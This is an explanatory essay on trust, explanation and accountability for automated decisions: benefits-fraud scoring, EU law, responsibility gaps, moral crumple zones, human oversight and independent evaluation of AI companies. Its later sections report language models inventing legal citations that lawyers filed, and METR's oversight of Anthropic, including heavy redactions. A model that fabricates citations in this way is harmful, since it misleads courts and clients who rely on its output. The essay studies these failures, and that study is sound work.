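Guidelines often ask for AI that is both explainable and trusted, on the theory that explanations create trust. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) argues that the two aims conflict. An explanation improves a decision only if the decision-maker examines the explanation critically. Trust, on the paper's account, which is much like Nguyen's, is a disposition not to question what one trusts. A hospital that wants doctors to trust its software and also to scrutinize each explanation is therefore asking for incompatible attitudes. Good explanations may even defeat their purpose, because a doctor who trusts the software as a result of them has less reason to read the next one.

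The conflict arises when one person has to deal with one output, but people can question a thing at one time and trust it at another, as Nguyen's climber does with her rope. A caseworker can trust software to find the relevant records and still ask whether they show fraud. Some uses of explanations also don't depend on the operator's attention. The paper accepts that investigators can use explanations to trace a malfunction afterwards, and that the people affected can use them to contest a decision.

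It suggests having some people trust the system and others scrutinize it. The benefits office does part of this if a statistician tests the scores while caseworkers accept them. But the statistician works with totals, so would never learn that a bank had moved one claimant's account without asking her. Somebody also has to examine individual explanations. A second caseworker might do this for a while, but after a few months of good scores he could come to trust the system as much as the first does.

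The claimant may be the best person to scrutinize her case. She has no reason to trust the score, she knows things about her life that the office doesn't, and she has a lot to lose. But she can't do it alone, because she won't report frauds that the system missed, and she may not reply if she is ill or can't understand the office's letter. If the office then treats her silence as agreement, nobody will have scrutinized her case.

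### What citizens can do with an explanation

An office can give the claimant a *counterfactual explanation*, which identifies a change that would have led to a different result. For example, an immigration office might tell an applicant that she would have received a residence permit with more money in the bank. Officials can find such changes by altering the system's inputs, without revealing the model. The applicant needs no technical training to understand the explanation.

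Pamuk accepts that this helps people to get what they want, but argues that it also gives the state more power over them. Her example is child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software estimates the risk to children reported to the authorities, and staff use the score to help decide whether to investigate. If officials in such a system told parents that they could keep their child by moving to a new home or giving up alcohol, the parents would have little choice but to try, even if nobody could tell them why the change mattered. Several changes might lower the score, so whoever chooses which one to recommend also influences how the family lives. The advice treats the problem as the parents' own, and they have no way to question the standard the system used to judge them.

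This objection matters less when someone uses a counterfactual to dispute a past decision. The claimant can't undo her bank changes and may not want advice about her next account. But once she knows the changes made the difference, she can give the office evidence that they were innocent.

A government could instead publish how its model works. Pamuk thinks the public would then depend on experts to interpret the details, and these experts often work for the companies that built the system. Allegheny County was unusually open, publishing much of its data and methods and commissioning outside evaluations, but researchers disagreed about the results. The system's designers reported less racial bias in a paper, while other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions, which staff had reduced by mistrusting the scores. Pamuk objects that this remained a dispute among experts. County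 officials never explained their trade-offs in a public forum where the affected families could respond.

She wants officials to give a *system-level justification*, defending what a system is for, what they designed it to achieve, and who gains or loses from it. In 2020, after the UK government cancelled A-level exams because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator awarded grades using an algorithm that relied on each school's past results and on how students ranked within their school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. One of these students would have learned from a counterfactual explanation that she needed to rank higher in her class. The public was angrier about the policy of keeping grades close to those of earlier years, which held good students back because of their schools' past results. The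 government abandoned the grades within days, and the head of the regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant lost their posts.

The case supports Pamuk, but it was unusually easy for the public to scrutinise. The algorithm did not use machine learning, as she notes, and it affected a whole year group on the same morning. Claimants who lose their payments one at a time may never learn that others are in the same position, just as subpostmasters didn't. Justifying the policy also doesn't explain the decision about an individual. The claimant might agree that the office needs a way to find fraud and still want to know why it suspected her.

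Publishing a rule does not justify it either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent system that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Everyone could understand this rule, and knowing it would make them trust the system less.

### Whether people face a lower standard

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues objected that people who demand transparent AI hold machines to a higher standard than humans, whose thinking nobody can inspect either. If we insist on more transparency from software, we may reject a better system in favor of a person who is just as opaque.

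People's explanations of their own decisions can be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A caseworker who says that a claimant's story "didn't add up" may know just as little about what made him suspicious.

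Babic and colleagues respond by separating the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that justify the act. An appeal court checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what really moved him. On this view, the office doesn't need to know how a score arose if it can justify the suspension on other grounds, such as bank statements that show undeclared income. This would answer the claimant well if somebody has found those statements, but if the score is the office's only ground for suspicion, its letter can give no other reason.

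The actual reason for a decision still matters if it was something like the claimant's nationality, because an official can find a respectable reason for a prejudiced decision. Software is easier to test for this than people are. An office can change the nationality on a thousand records, run them again, and count how many scores change, but it can't have a caseworker decide the same case afresh with only the nationality changed. The test won't catch every kind of discrimination, since an address can reveal much the same information. It seems fair to ask more of software because the office can find out more. A fault in the software may also affect every claimant, whereas one caseworker's prejudice affects only their own cases.

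In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) thinks both sides of this dispute compare AI with the wrong people. We don't expect a structural engineer or a specialist doctor to give reasons that most people can follow. Patients trust doctors because institutions train and license them. Ross argues that people want transparency largely as a sign that a system is trustworthy, so other evidence of trustworthiness could sometimes take its place.

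Ross would allow an opaque system in a serious matter only if people and transparent models have not done the task on the same scale, no transparent model could do it, and nobody could explain the opaque one in the time available. She adapts this test from Hardwig's account of when laypeople should defer to experts, and she expects many systems already in use to fail it. The benefits office's software might be one of them, because a short list of rules could perhaps find nearly as many frauds. Ross quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes task that needed a black box. Rudin's claim is less plausible today for tasks that involve text or images, where simple models rarely perform nearly as well as complex ones. But a benefits record consists mostly of dates, addresses and sums of money, so the office should at least have tried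 a simpler model first.

The comparison with experts, like London's comparison with medicines, works better for patients than for claimants. When a prosecutor uses an expert's opinion against a defendant, the defence can question the expert and call another. The claimant's position is closer to the defendant's than to a patient's, since the office uses the score against her.

### What European law requires

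In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and she wanted to know how the agency had reached its result.

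The court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

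The words "actually applied" may be a problem for methods such as LIME, which only approximate what a system did. The court did not say how close an approximation has to be.

The GDPR's rule covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. A company can't always avoid it by having somebody else make the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. But if an investigator really examines the claimant's file and reaches her own view, the rule may not apply.

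Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those cases, though the Act's rules on high-risk systems take effect in stages. The article applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, even if a person makes the final decision. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits, or to reduce or withdraw those benefits. If such a decision seriously affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the authority for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

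An office might satisfy Article 86 without understanding the score. It could tell the claimant that the score led an investigator to open her file and that he then found an undeclared account. If the investigator had found nothing and followed the score, the office would struggle to name the main elements of its decision without explaining how the system produced the score.

The ruling and the AI Act both give rights to individuals, but neither binds a benefits office in Britain, although British data protection law grew out of the GDPR. Article 13 of the Act serves operators such as the caseworker by requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output. None of these provisions gives voters a right to ask why an office set its threshold at 80.

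## Who answers when an automated decision goes wrong

A claimant who proves the office stopped her payments by mistake will want someone to answer for it. The vendor trained the software, managers chose the threshold of 80, and a caseworker suspended the money. Each can say they had no way of knowing the software would be wrong about her. Philosophers have debated the strength of this defence for two decades.

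### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary devices. If someone burns down his house with a candle that is working normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This division seems fair because responsibility follows control. The user knows what the device will do from a manual or, in the case of a candle, from common knowledge, and he accepts responsibility by using it on those terms. If it does something else, he didn't have the control he thought he had.

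A machine that learns may leave both the maker and the user without enough control. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The lift improves by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. Its manufacturer could not have predicted this one, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The building's managers knew even less about what it would do. The argument runs:

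1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they had enough knowledge and control to prevent it.
2. Nobody has that knowledge and control over some of the things that learning machines do.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm that results.

Matthias concludes that societies must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap. He doesn't think a human checker would close it. One of his examples is a lung cancer detection program for places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program.

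The argument works best for machines that keep learning during use. The benefits office's software stays the same between updates, so the vendor can test the version that scores the claimants. The first premise also depends on how much a person has to foresee. Matthias says in a footnote that statistics do not help, since knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly is no guarantee against a particular error. But people often answer for harms they could foresee only in general. A haulage firm that sends out lorries with worn brakes answers for the crashes, even though it can't tell beforehand which lorries will crash. The office's managers could have worked out from the vendor's figures that the software would flag about 490 honest claimants, though not which ones.

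### The decision to use the machine

The most direct reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. He partly accepts this, writing that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but he distinguishes that from responsibility for what one lift did on a particular occasion. For the claimant, though, the earlier decisions matter more. Managers had full control over the decision to stop payments before anyone had investigated.

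Managers may owe an explanation when an automated decision goes wrong, even if they are not to blame. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) compares harm done by a person's machine with harm done by a subordinate or a pet.

Whoever decides to use an automated system has to account for what it does, but they don't deserve blame for all of it. An office might test its software thoroughly, investigate every flag and still harm someone through a fault that no one had seen before. Blaming its managers would punish them for bad luck. They would still have to explain what happened, and their explanation might show that they acted well.

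Some philosophers think Matthias treated several problems as one, and they distinguish four gaps. A *culpability gap*, the one Matthias described, exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. A *moral accountability gap* exists when the people involved can't make sense of their own part in a decision or explain it to others, as when the caseworker can't say why she thought the claimant dishonest. A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. An *active responsibility gap* exists before anything goes wrong, when the people who build or use a system don't know or don't care what they should do to prevent harm. Closing one gap can leave the others open. A manager who resigns over the wrongful suspensions closes the culpability gap, but his successor may still be unable to explain any of the scores.

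### Compensation without a culprit

Charles Rathkopf and Bert Heinrichs think that machine learning causes some harms for which it is hard to blame anyone. A person is usually to blame only if she knew what might happen or neglected to find out. Developers cannot predict what form a "strange error" will take, and no further test would have told them, so they have not neglected anything. But Rathkopf and Heinrichs expect that someone will nearly always bear some blame, though perhaps much less than the victim thinks the harm deserves. Many errors are not strange, and thorough testing would reveal them. Developers also know by now that strange errors happen, so they can be at fault for releasing a system as if it would make none.

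They therefore want victims to be compensated whether or not a culprit is found, while the search for one goes on. Governments already do this for some other risks. Since 1988 the United States has paid people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A levy on AI systems in hospitals could work similarly.

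The usual objection to no-fault compensation is that people take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes. Whether that happens here depends largely on who funds the scheme. Suppose each of the 490 honest claimants whose payments the office stopped received £300, without having to show negligence. The total would be £147,000. If a national fund paid, the office's managers could ignore the bill. If the money came out of their own budget, they would have a reason to check files before stopping anyone's payments. They would also have a reason not to admit mistakes, so someone outside the office would have to decide who qualified.

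New EU product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The rules cover injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so a claimant who went without her benefit for two months could not use them, even in an EU country.

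### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has found that somebody often takes too much of the blame when an automated system fails, whereas philosophers worry that nobody will take it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator can absorb the blame for an accident much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, except that the crumple zone protects the driver and the operator protects the machine. The operator is usually the person nearest to the accident, but had only limited control over what happened.

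One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. French investigators described a combination of causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

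Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot still meets the certification standard, so the failure is counted as the pilot's. The younger pilots had gained most of their experience in aircraft they mainly monitored, which left them poorly prepared for an emergency that required them to fly by hand.

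Elish accepts that operators can be at fault. The pilots made a fatal mistake, and so did the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, who shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But their control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had tolerated the clogged filters that started the trouble. The press can also assign blame correctly. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the machine. Elish points out that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the cause. Operators are most likely to become crumple zones in the first days after a spectacular accident.

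In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company had no criminal liability. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so the case is less clear than Flight 447. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency people develop when watching a machine that seldom fails.

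### Reviewers in name only

Institutions often promise that a person makes the final decision. Engineers call this having a person "in the loop", as opposed to "on the loop", where the system acts by itself but a person can step in. Either arrangement can be a safeguard, but it can also give the institution an excuse when a decision goes wrong.

Suppose the benefits office requires a caseworker to approve every suspension and gives her 40 flagged claims a day. In an eight-hour day, she has 12 minutes for each. If it takes 40 minutes to read a claimant's bank statements properly, she can examine 12 files and must decide the other 28 from the score alone, but she signs all 40. When one of those 28 decisions turns out to be wrong, the office can assure the claimant that a trained member of staff reviewed the claim, then discipline the caseworker for not reading the file, without questioning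 the manager who set the daily quota.

The manager might say in his defence that the caseworker could have told him the target was impossible, or that she spent her time badly. The office's own records would help to settle this. Nearly three in four of the software's flags were wrong, so a caseworker who upheld 95% of them can't have been checking much, and a manager who saw that figure every month had no good reason to think she was.

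In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed software and avoid answering for it. His findings don't justify letting a machine act alone. A caseworker with 12 files a day could provide the oversight, though the office would then save much less money.

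### What accountability can and cannot do

Even a caseworker who reads every file may not answer to the people her decisions affect. Lechterman points out that "accountability" covers two relationships. In one, a person who has done harm answers to those affected by it. In the other, a person given a task reports to whoever assigned it. He cites a study of the World Bank by Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who found it highly accountable to the governments that authorize it but not to the people whose lives its decisions affect. Similarly, a caseworker who clears her 40 files is fully accountable to her manager in the second sense, but that does not make her accountable to the claimant.

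Lechterman also argues that accountability cannot fix every fault of AI. It is mainly a way to check whether people have kept to a standard, so someone has to agree on the standard first. An official who faithfully carries out the orders of a genocidal regime is, in many respects, perfectly accountable. The benefits office could honestly report that it had stopped the payments of 490 innocent people to catch 180 fraudsters. Auditors cannot settle whether that was acceptable, because it is a political and moral question.

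Still, Lechterman thinks that institutions should have to give accounts while people are arguing about standards. Some wrongs are obvious under any reasonable standard, and the accounts may reveal them. The accounts also give people something definite to argue about. For example, members of parliament can't debate the 490 suspensions until they know about them.

### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

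Courts have an easier task with lawyers, because everyone agrees that a case cited in a legal brief has to exist. Language models sometimes invent cases, complete with names and dates, and lawyers have filed them. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. The database listed 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

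| Quarter of 2026 | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to late November | 117 |

Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better models, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The last figure covers less than eight weeks, and some decisions may not have reached him yet. He does not try to count every false citation, so the total leaves out invented citations that no judge noticed. The total also includes people who had no lawyer. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, who found that they accounted for most of the American cases.

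In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee reports that his separate British count reached 100 in October, including suspected cases.

The penalties vary widely. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Ending a case can also hurt a client who never saw the brief. In Canada, a disciplinary tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest such figure in the country.

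Three lawyers broke the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI citation errors, but a judge in Delaware sanctioned only two of them, at $3,000 (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. He might easily have taken the blame for his colleagues' work.

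On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with two invented cases cited in a lawyer's brief, without finding out where they came from. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly but said she had not used generative AI to write that part of the brief. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, referred her for possible discipline, and repeated that lawyers must verify what they cite whether or not they use AI.

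This is a strong practical answer to Matthias. Nobody can predict which case a language model will invent, but a lawyer can still control what she files by looking up each case before she signs the brief. Specialist tools require the same check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents still gave false or unsupported information 17% to 33% of the time. The lawyer also has to read each case, because a quick search won't reveal that the model has misdescribed a real one. The caseworker has no comparable way to look up whether a claimant is honest.

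### Police, facial recognition and the AI Act

Police can check a computer's suggestion by investigating, but they do not always do so. On 14 July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee after facial recognition software linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Vagle (2026) reports in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that she had proof of being in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, which an investigation before the arrest would readily have found. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve.

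If facial recognition software compared a suspect with three billion photographs and wrongly matched only one in ten million, it would still return 300 false matches. The people in those photographs would all look like the suspect, because the software selects for resemblance. An officer who compares the two faces and sees a resemblance is therefore repeating the software's test. To learn anything new, the officer has to check something else, such as where the person was when the crime happened.

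Everyone involved could blame someone else. The manufacturer said its product was only one tool in an investigation and that trained officers had to corroborate its results independently. West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI, and changed their policies. They apologised for any effect on the community's trust, but Vagle notes that they did not apologise to Lipps. They also did not say how their policies had led to her arrest. It is still unclear how much anyone checked before the warrant.

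An English police officer who misused AI could not blame anyone else. He gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for a statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarising a report in the Guardian, says that Court of Appeal judges condemned the practice and that the force took the officer off frontline duty. The offender's four-year sentence stood. The same report describes at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

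Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to make human oversight more than a formality. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard the output or stop the system. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since reminders did little in the experiments and even trained doctors followed faulty advice. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. That could help the caseworker challenge her manager, but the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing each file.

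For facial recognition of the kind that led to Lipps's arrest, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police where it would be disproportionate. Even when two officers do check a match, they could make the same mistake if they only look at the same two photographs.

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including many in policing and public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

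The Act does not cover military systems. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the deaths at the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that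 he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The public still doesn't know whether software proposed the school as a target, who approved the strike, or what that person was able to check first.

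## Conditions for trust that stays accountable

Before an institution switches a system on, it can decide who will check it, who may challenge it and who will have to explain its mistakes. Trust in the system is warranted, and somebody stays answerable for its decisions, when six conditions hold:

1. Evidence shows that the system is reliable for this task and for the people it will affect.
2. Somebody runs a check that would reveal a failure.
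3. The checker is independent of anyone who would lose by bad news.
4. The people affected can contest a decision.
5. A named party can find out what happened in a particular case.
6. That party faces consequences when the system does harm.

These conditions are too demanding for film recommendations, but they suit decisions that can seriously harm people, such as stopping someone's benefit payments. Some mainly give people good reason to trust the system, while others mainly keep someone answerable.

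### What goes wrong when one condition is missing

Suppose a hospital buys software to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and uses it on a children's ward although the makers tested it only on adults. The hospital does everything else well, so if the software misses sick children, the hospital will find out, explain itself and pay compensation. But the nurses had no good reason to trust the software on the first day. Evidence of reliability warrants trust but adds little to accountability, because a hospital can answer fully for a foolish purchase.

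A check that would reveal failure keeps trust from being blind and keeps it accountable, since nobody can demand an explanation for a fault that nobody has noticed. Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag possible fraud, and an independent auditor compares the flags each month with the caseworkers' final decisions. If the caseworkers nearly always follow the software, the flags and decisions will match however bad the flags become. Appeals will expose some wrongful suspensions but not missed fraud, because the people committing it have no reason to appeal. The office's trust in the software to catch fraud is then blind, because the office would trust it just as much if it stopped catching any.

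Independent checking also serves both purposes. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Aviation had skilled investigators, and families could sue. But the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees, and a congressional committee found in 2020 that some of them had not passed on important information.

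The right to contest a decision matters mainly for accountability. An office might wrongly suspend only one claimant in 200, pass every audit, and employ a manager who can trace any decision and loses her bonus if errors rise. But if the office refuses to hear the claimant whose bank moved her account, it is accountable to its auditor but not to that claimant. Appeals also give some warrant for trust, because they reveal errors that a sample of decisions misses.

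An office may also be penalized for a mistake it can't explain. Suppose its vendor replaces the software every month and keeps no old versions. A tribunal restores the claimant's payments and fines the office, but the manager who signed the letter can't tell her what went wrong or whether it will happen again. Naming someone as responsible ensures accountability only if that person has the records and the authority to investigate.

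Without consequences, an office could meet the other five conditions, publish a candid report on the 490 honest people whose payments it stopped, and wrongly stop payments again the next year. Consequences secure accountability directly, and they help keep trust warranted over time by giving the office a reason to keep checking. Cranefield and Oren count not only punishments as consequences but also new legislation, budgets or training that would prevent a repeat. Bryson wants local prosecutors to do most of the enforcement, so that it doesn't depend on specialist regulators alone.

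### How many clean checks are enough

Evidence of reliability often comes from a sample. Suppose the office's statistician picks *n* suspensions at random, investigates each one fully and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that any one of them contains no mistake is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the error rate were 1%, 300 checks would all be clean only about 4.9% of the time, and a higher rate would make that even less likely. After 300 clean checks, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. At the same confidence level, *n* clean checks put the error rate below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

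The result holds only for the kind of claims she sampled. If 30 of the 300 claimants had recently moved, the sample shows only that the error rate for people who move is below about 10%. The result also assumes that she recognizes every mistake. If she would spot only 80% of them, finding no errors in 300 checks shows that the error rate is under 1.25%. Even if she recognizes every mistake, a single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

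At 40 minutes a file, 300 checks take 200 hours. She would need 3,000 clean checks to support "under 0.1%", and those would take 2,000 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Whether a caseworker should check every suspension depends on what the checks prevent. A check pays when it costs less than

error rate × catch rate × loss.

Suppose 1% of suspensions are wrong, a caseworker who reads the file catches 80% of those mistakes, and each mistake does £5,000 of harm through missed rent and debt. Reading a file prevents an average of £40 of harm (1% × 80% × £5,000), so if it costs £15 of the caseworker's time, she should read it.

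But perhaps only £200 of the loss falls on the office, which has to correct its records and answer a complaint. The claimant bears the other £4,800. To the office, the check is worth 1% × 80% × £200 = £1.60, so if it considers only its own budget, it stops checking, even if nobody there is lazy or callous.

Accountability shifts the claimants' loss back to the office. If the office had to compensate claimants in full, the check would again be worth £40 to it. It would keep paying for a £15 check as long as it bore at least £1,875 of the loss.

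The compensation also has to reach people. If only one in four wrongly suspended claimants claims the £4,800, the office's average loss is £1,400, so a check is worth £11.20 to the office, which stops checking. If half of them claim, a check is worth £20.80 and the office keeps checking. A generous compensation rule could therefore fail if few people can find the complaints form. Real caseworkers have consciences and professional pride, however, so many would keep checking for longer than this calculation predicts.

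### How investigators explain air crashes

Aviation shows how the conditions can work together. On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, rolled over and crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. A similar crash in Colorado had killed 25 people in 1991, and the National Transportation Safety Board had ended that investigation without finding the cause.

The new investigation took more than four years, partly because the flight recorder had not captured the position of the rudder or its pedals. In one test, engineers pumped hot hydraulic fluid into a very cold rudder valve, and it jammed. Further work showed that a jam could make the rudder move the opposite way from what the pilot intended. In 1996 the crew of another 737 survived a similar roll and could describe it. Boeing argued that a pilot on Flight 427 might have pressed the wrong pedal, but the board concluded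 in 1999 that the valve had most likely jammed. It later revised its finding on the Colorado crash. The FAA ordered a redesign of the rudder controls and required recorders to capture more data.

The board has been separate from the FAA since 1975, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the manufacturer. It depends on manufacturers' engineers to help with tests, but it reaches its own conclusions, and people with a direct interest in an investigation can ask it to reconsider those conclusions. Without such a board, the pilots of Flight 427 might have become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a fault in the valve.

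The National Transportation Safety Board finds out what happened in an accident but does not punish anyone. Under international rules, accident investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. US law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The FAA can ground aircraft, and courts examine the evidence themselves to decide whether damages are owed. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Separating investigation from punishment gives people less reason to hide what they know.

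A benefits office could copy the division more easily than the thoroughness of air crash investigations. Air crashes are rare and obvious, so governments can spend years investigating one. A wrongful suspension of benefits can look exactly like a justified one, and an office may make hundreds. The office could still investigate a random sample in depth and look for patterns in complaints, as the Post Office failed to do with Horizon.

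### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Members of the public can't inspect an AI company's unreleased models, just as airline passengers can't inspect an engine. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would examine the company's models and safety practices on the public's behalf. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions.

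METR sent six people to Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

The first big test of this power came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

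METR's access had already let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version of the report, it said that the speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of two, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An outsider with only the public report could not have found this discrepancy.

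The redactions still weaken the check because outside researchers can't interpret the hidden evidence themselves, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access. A second evaluator with the same access could reduce the problem without revealing anything to competitors.

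Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Accounting rules would probably disqualify auditors in that position. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, that its need for good relations with them shaped the process. AI companies have also given METR access to models and tokens (the units in which they measure use) for its research.

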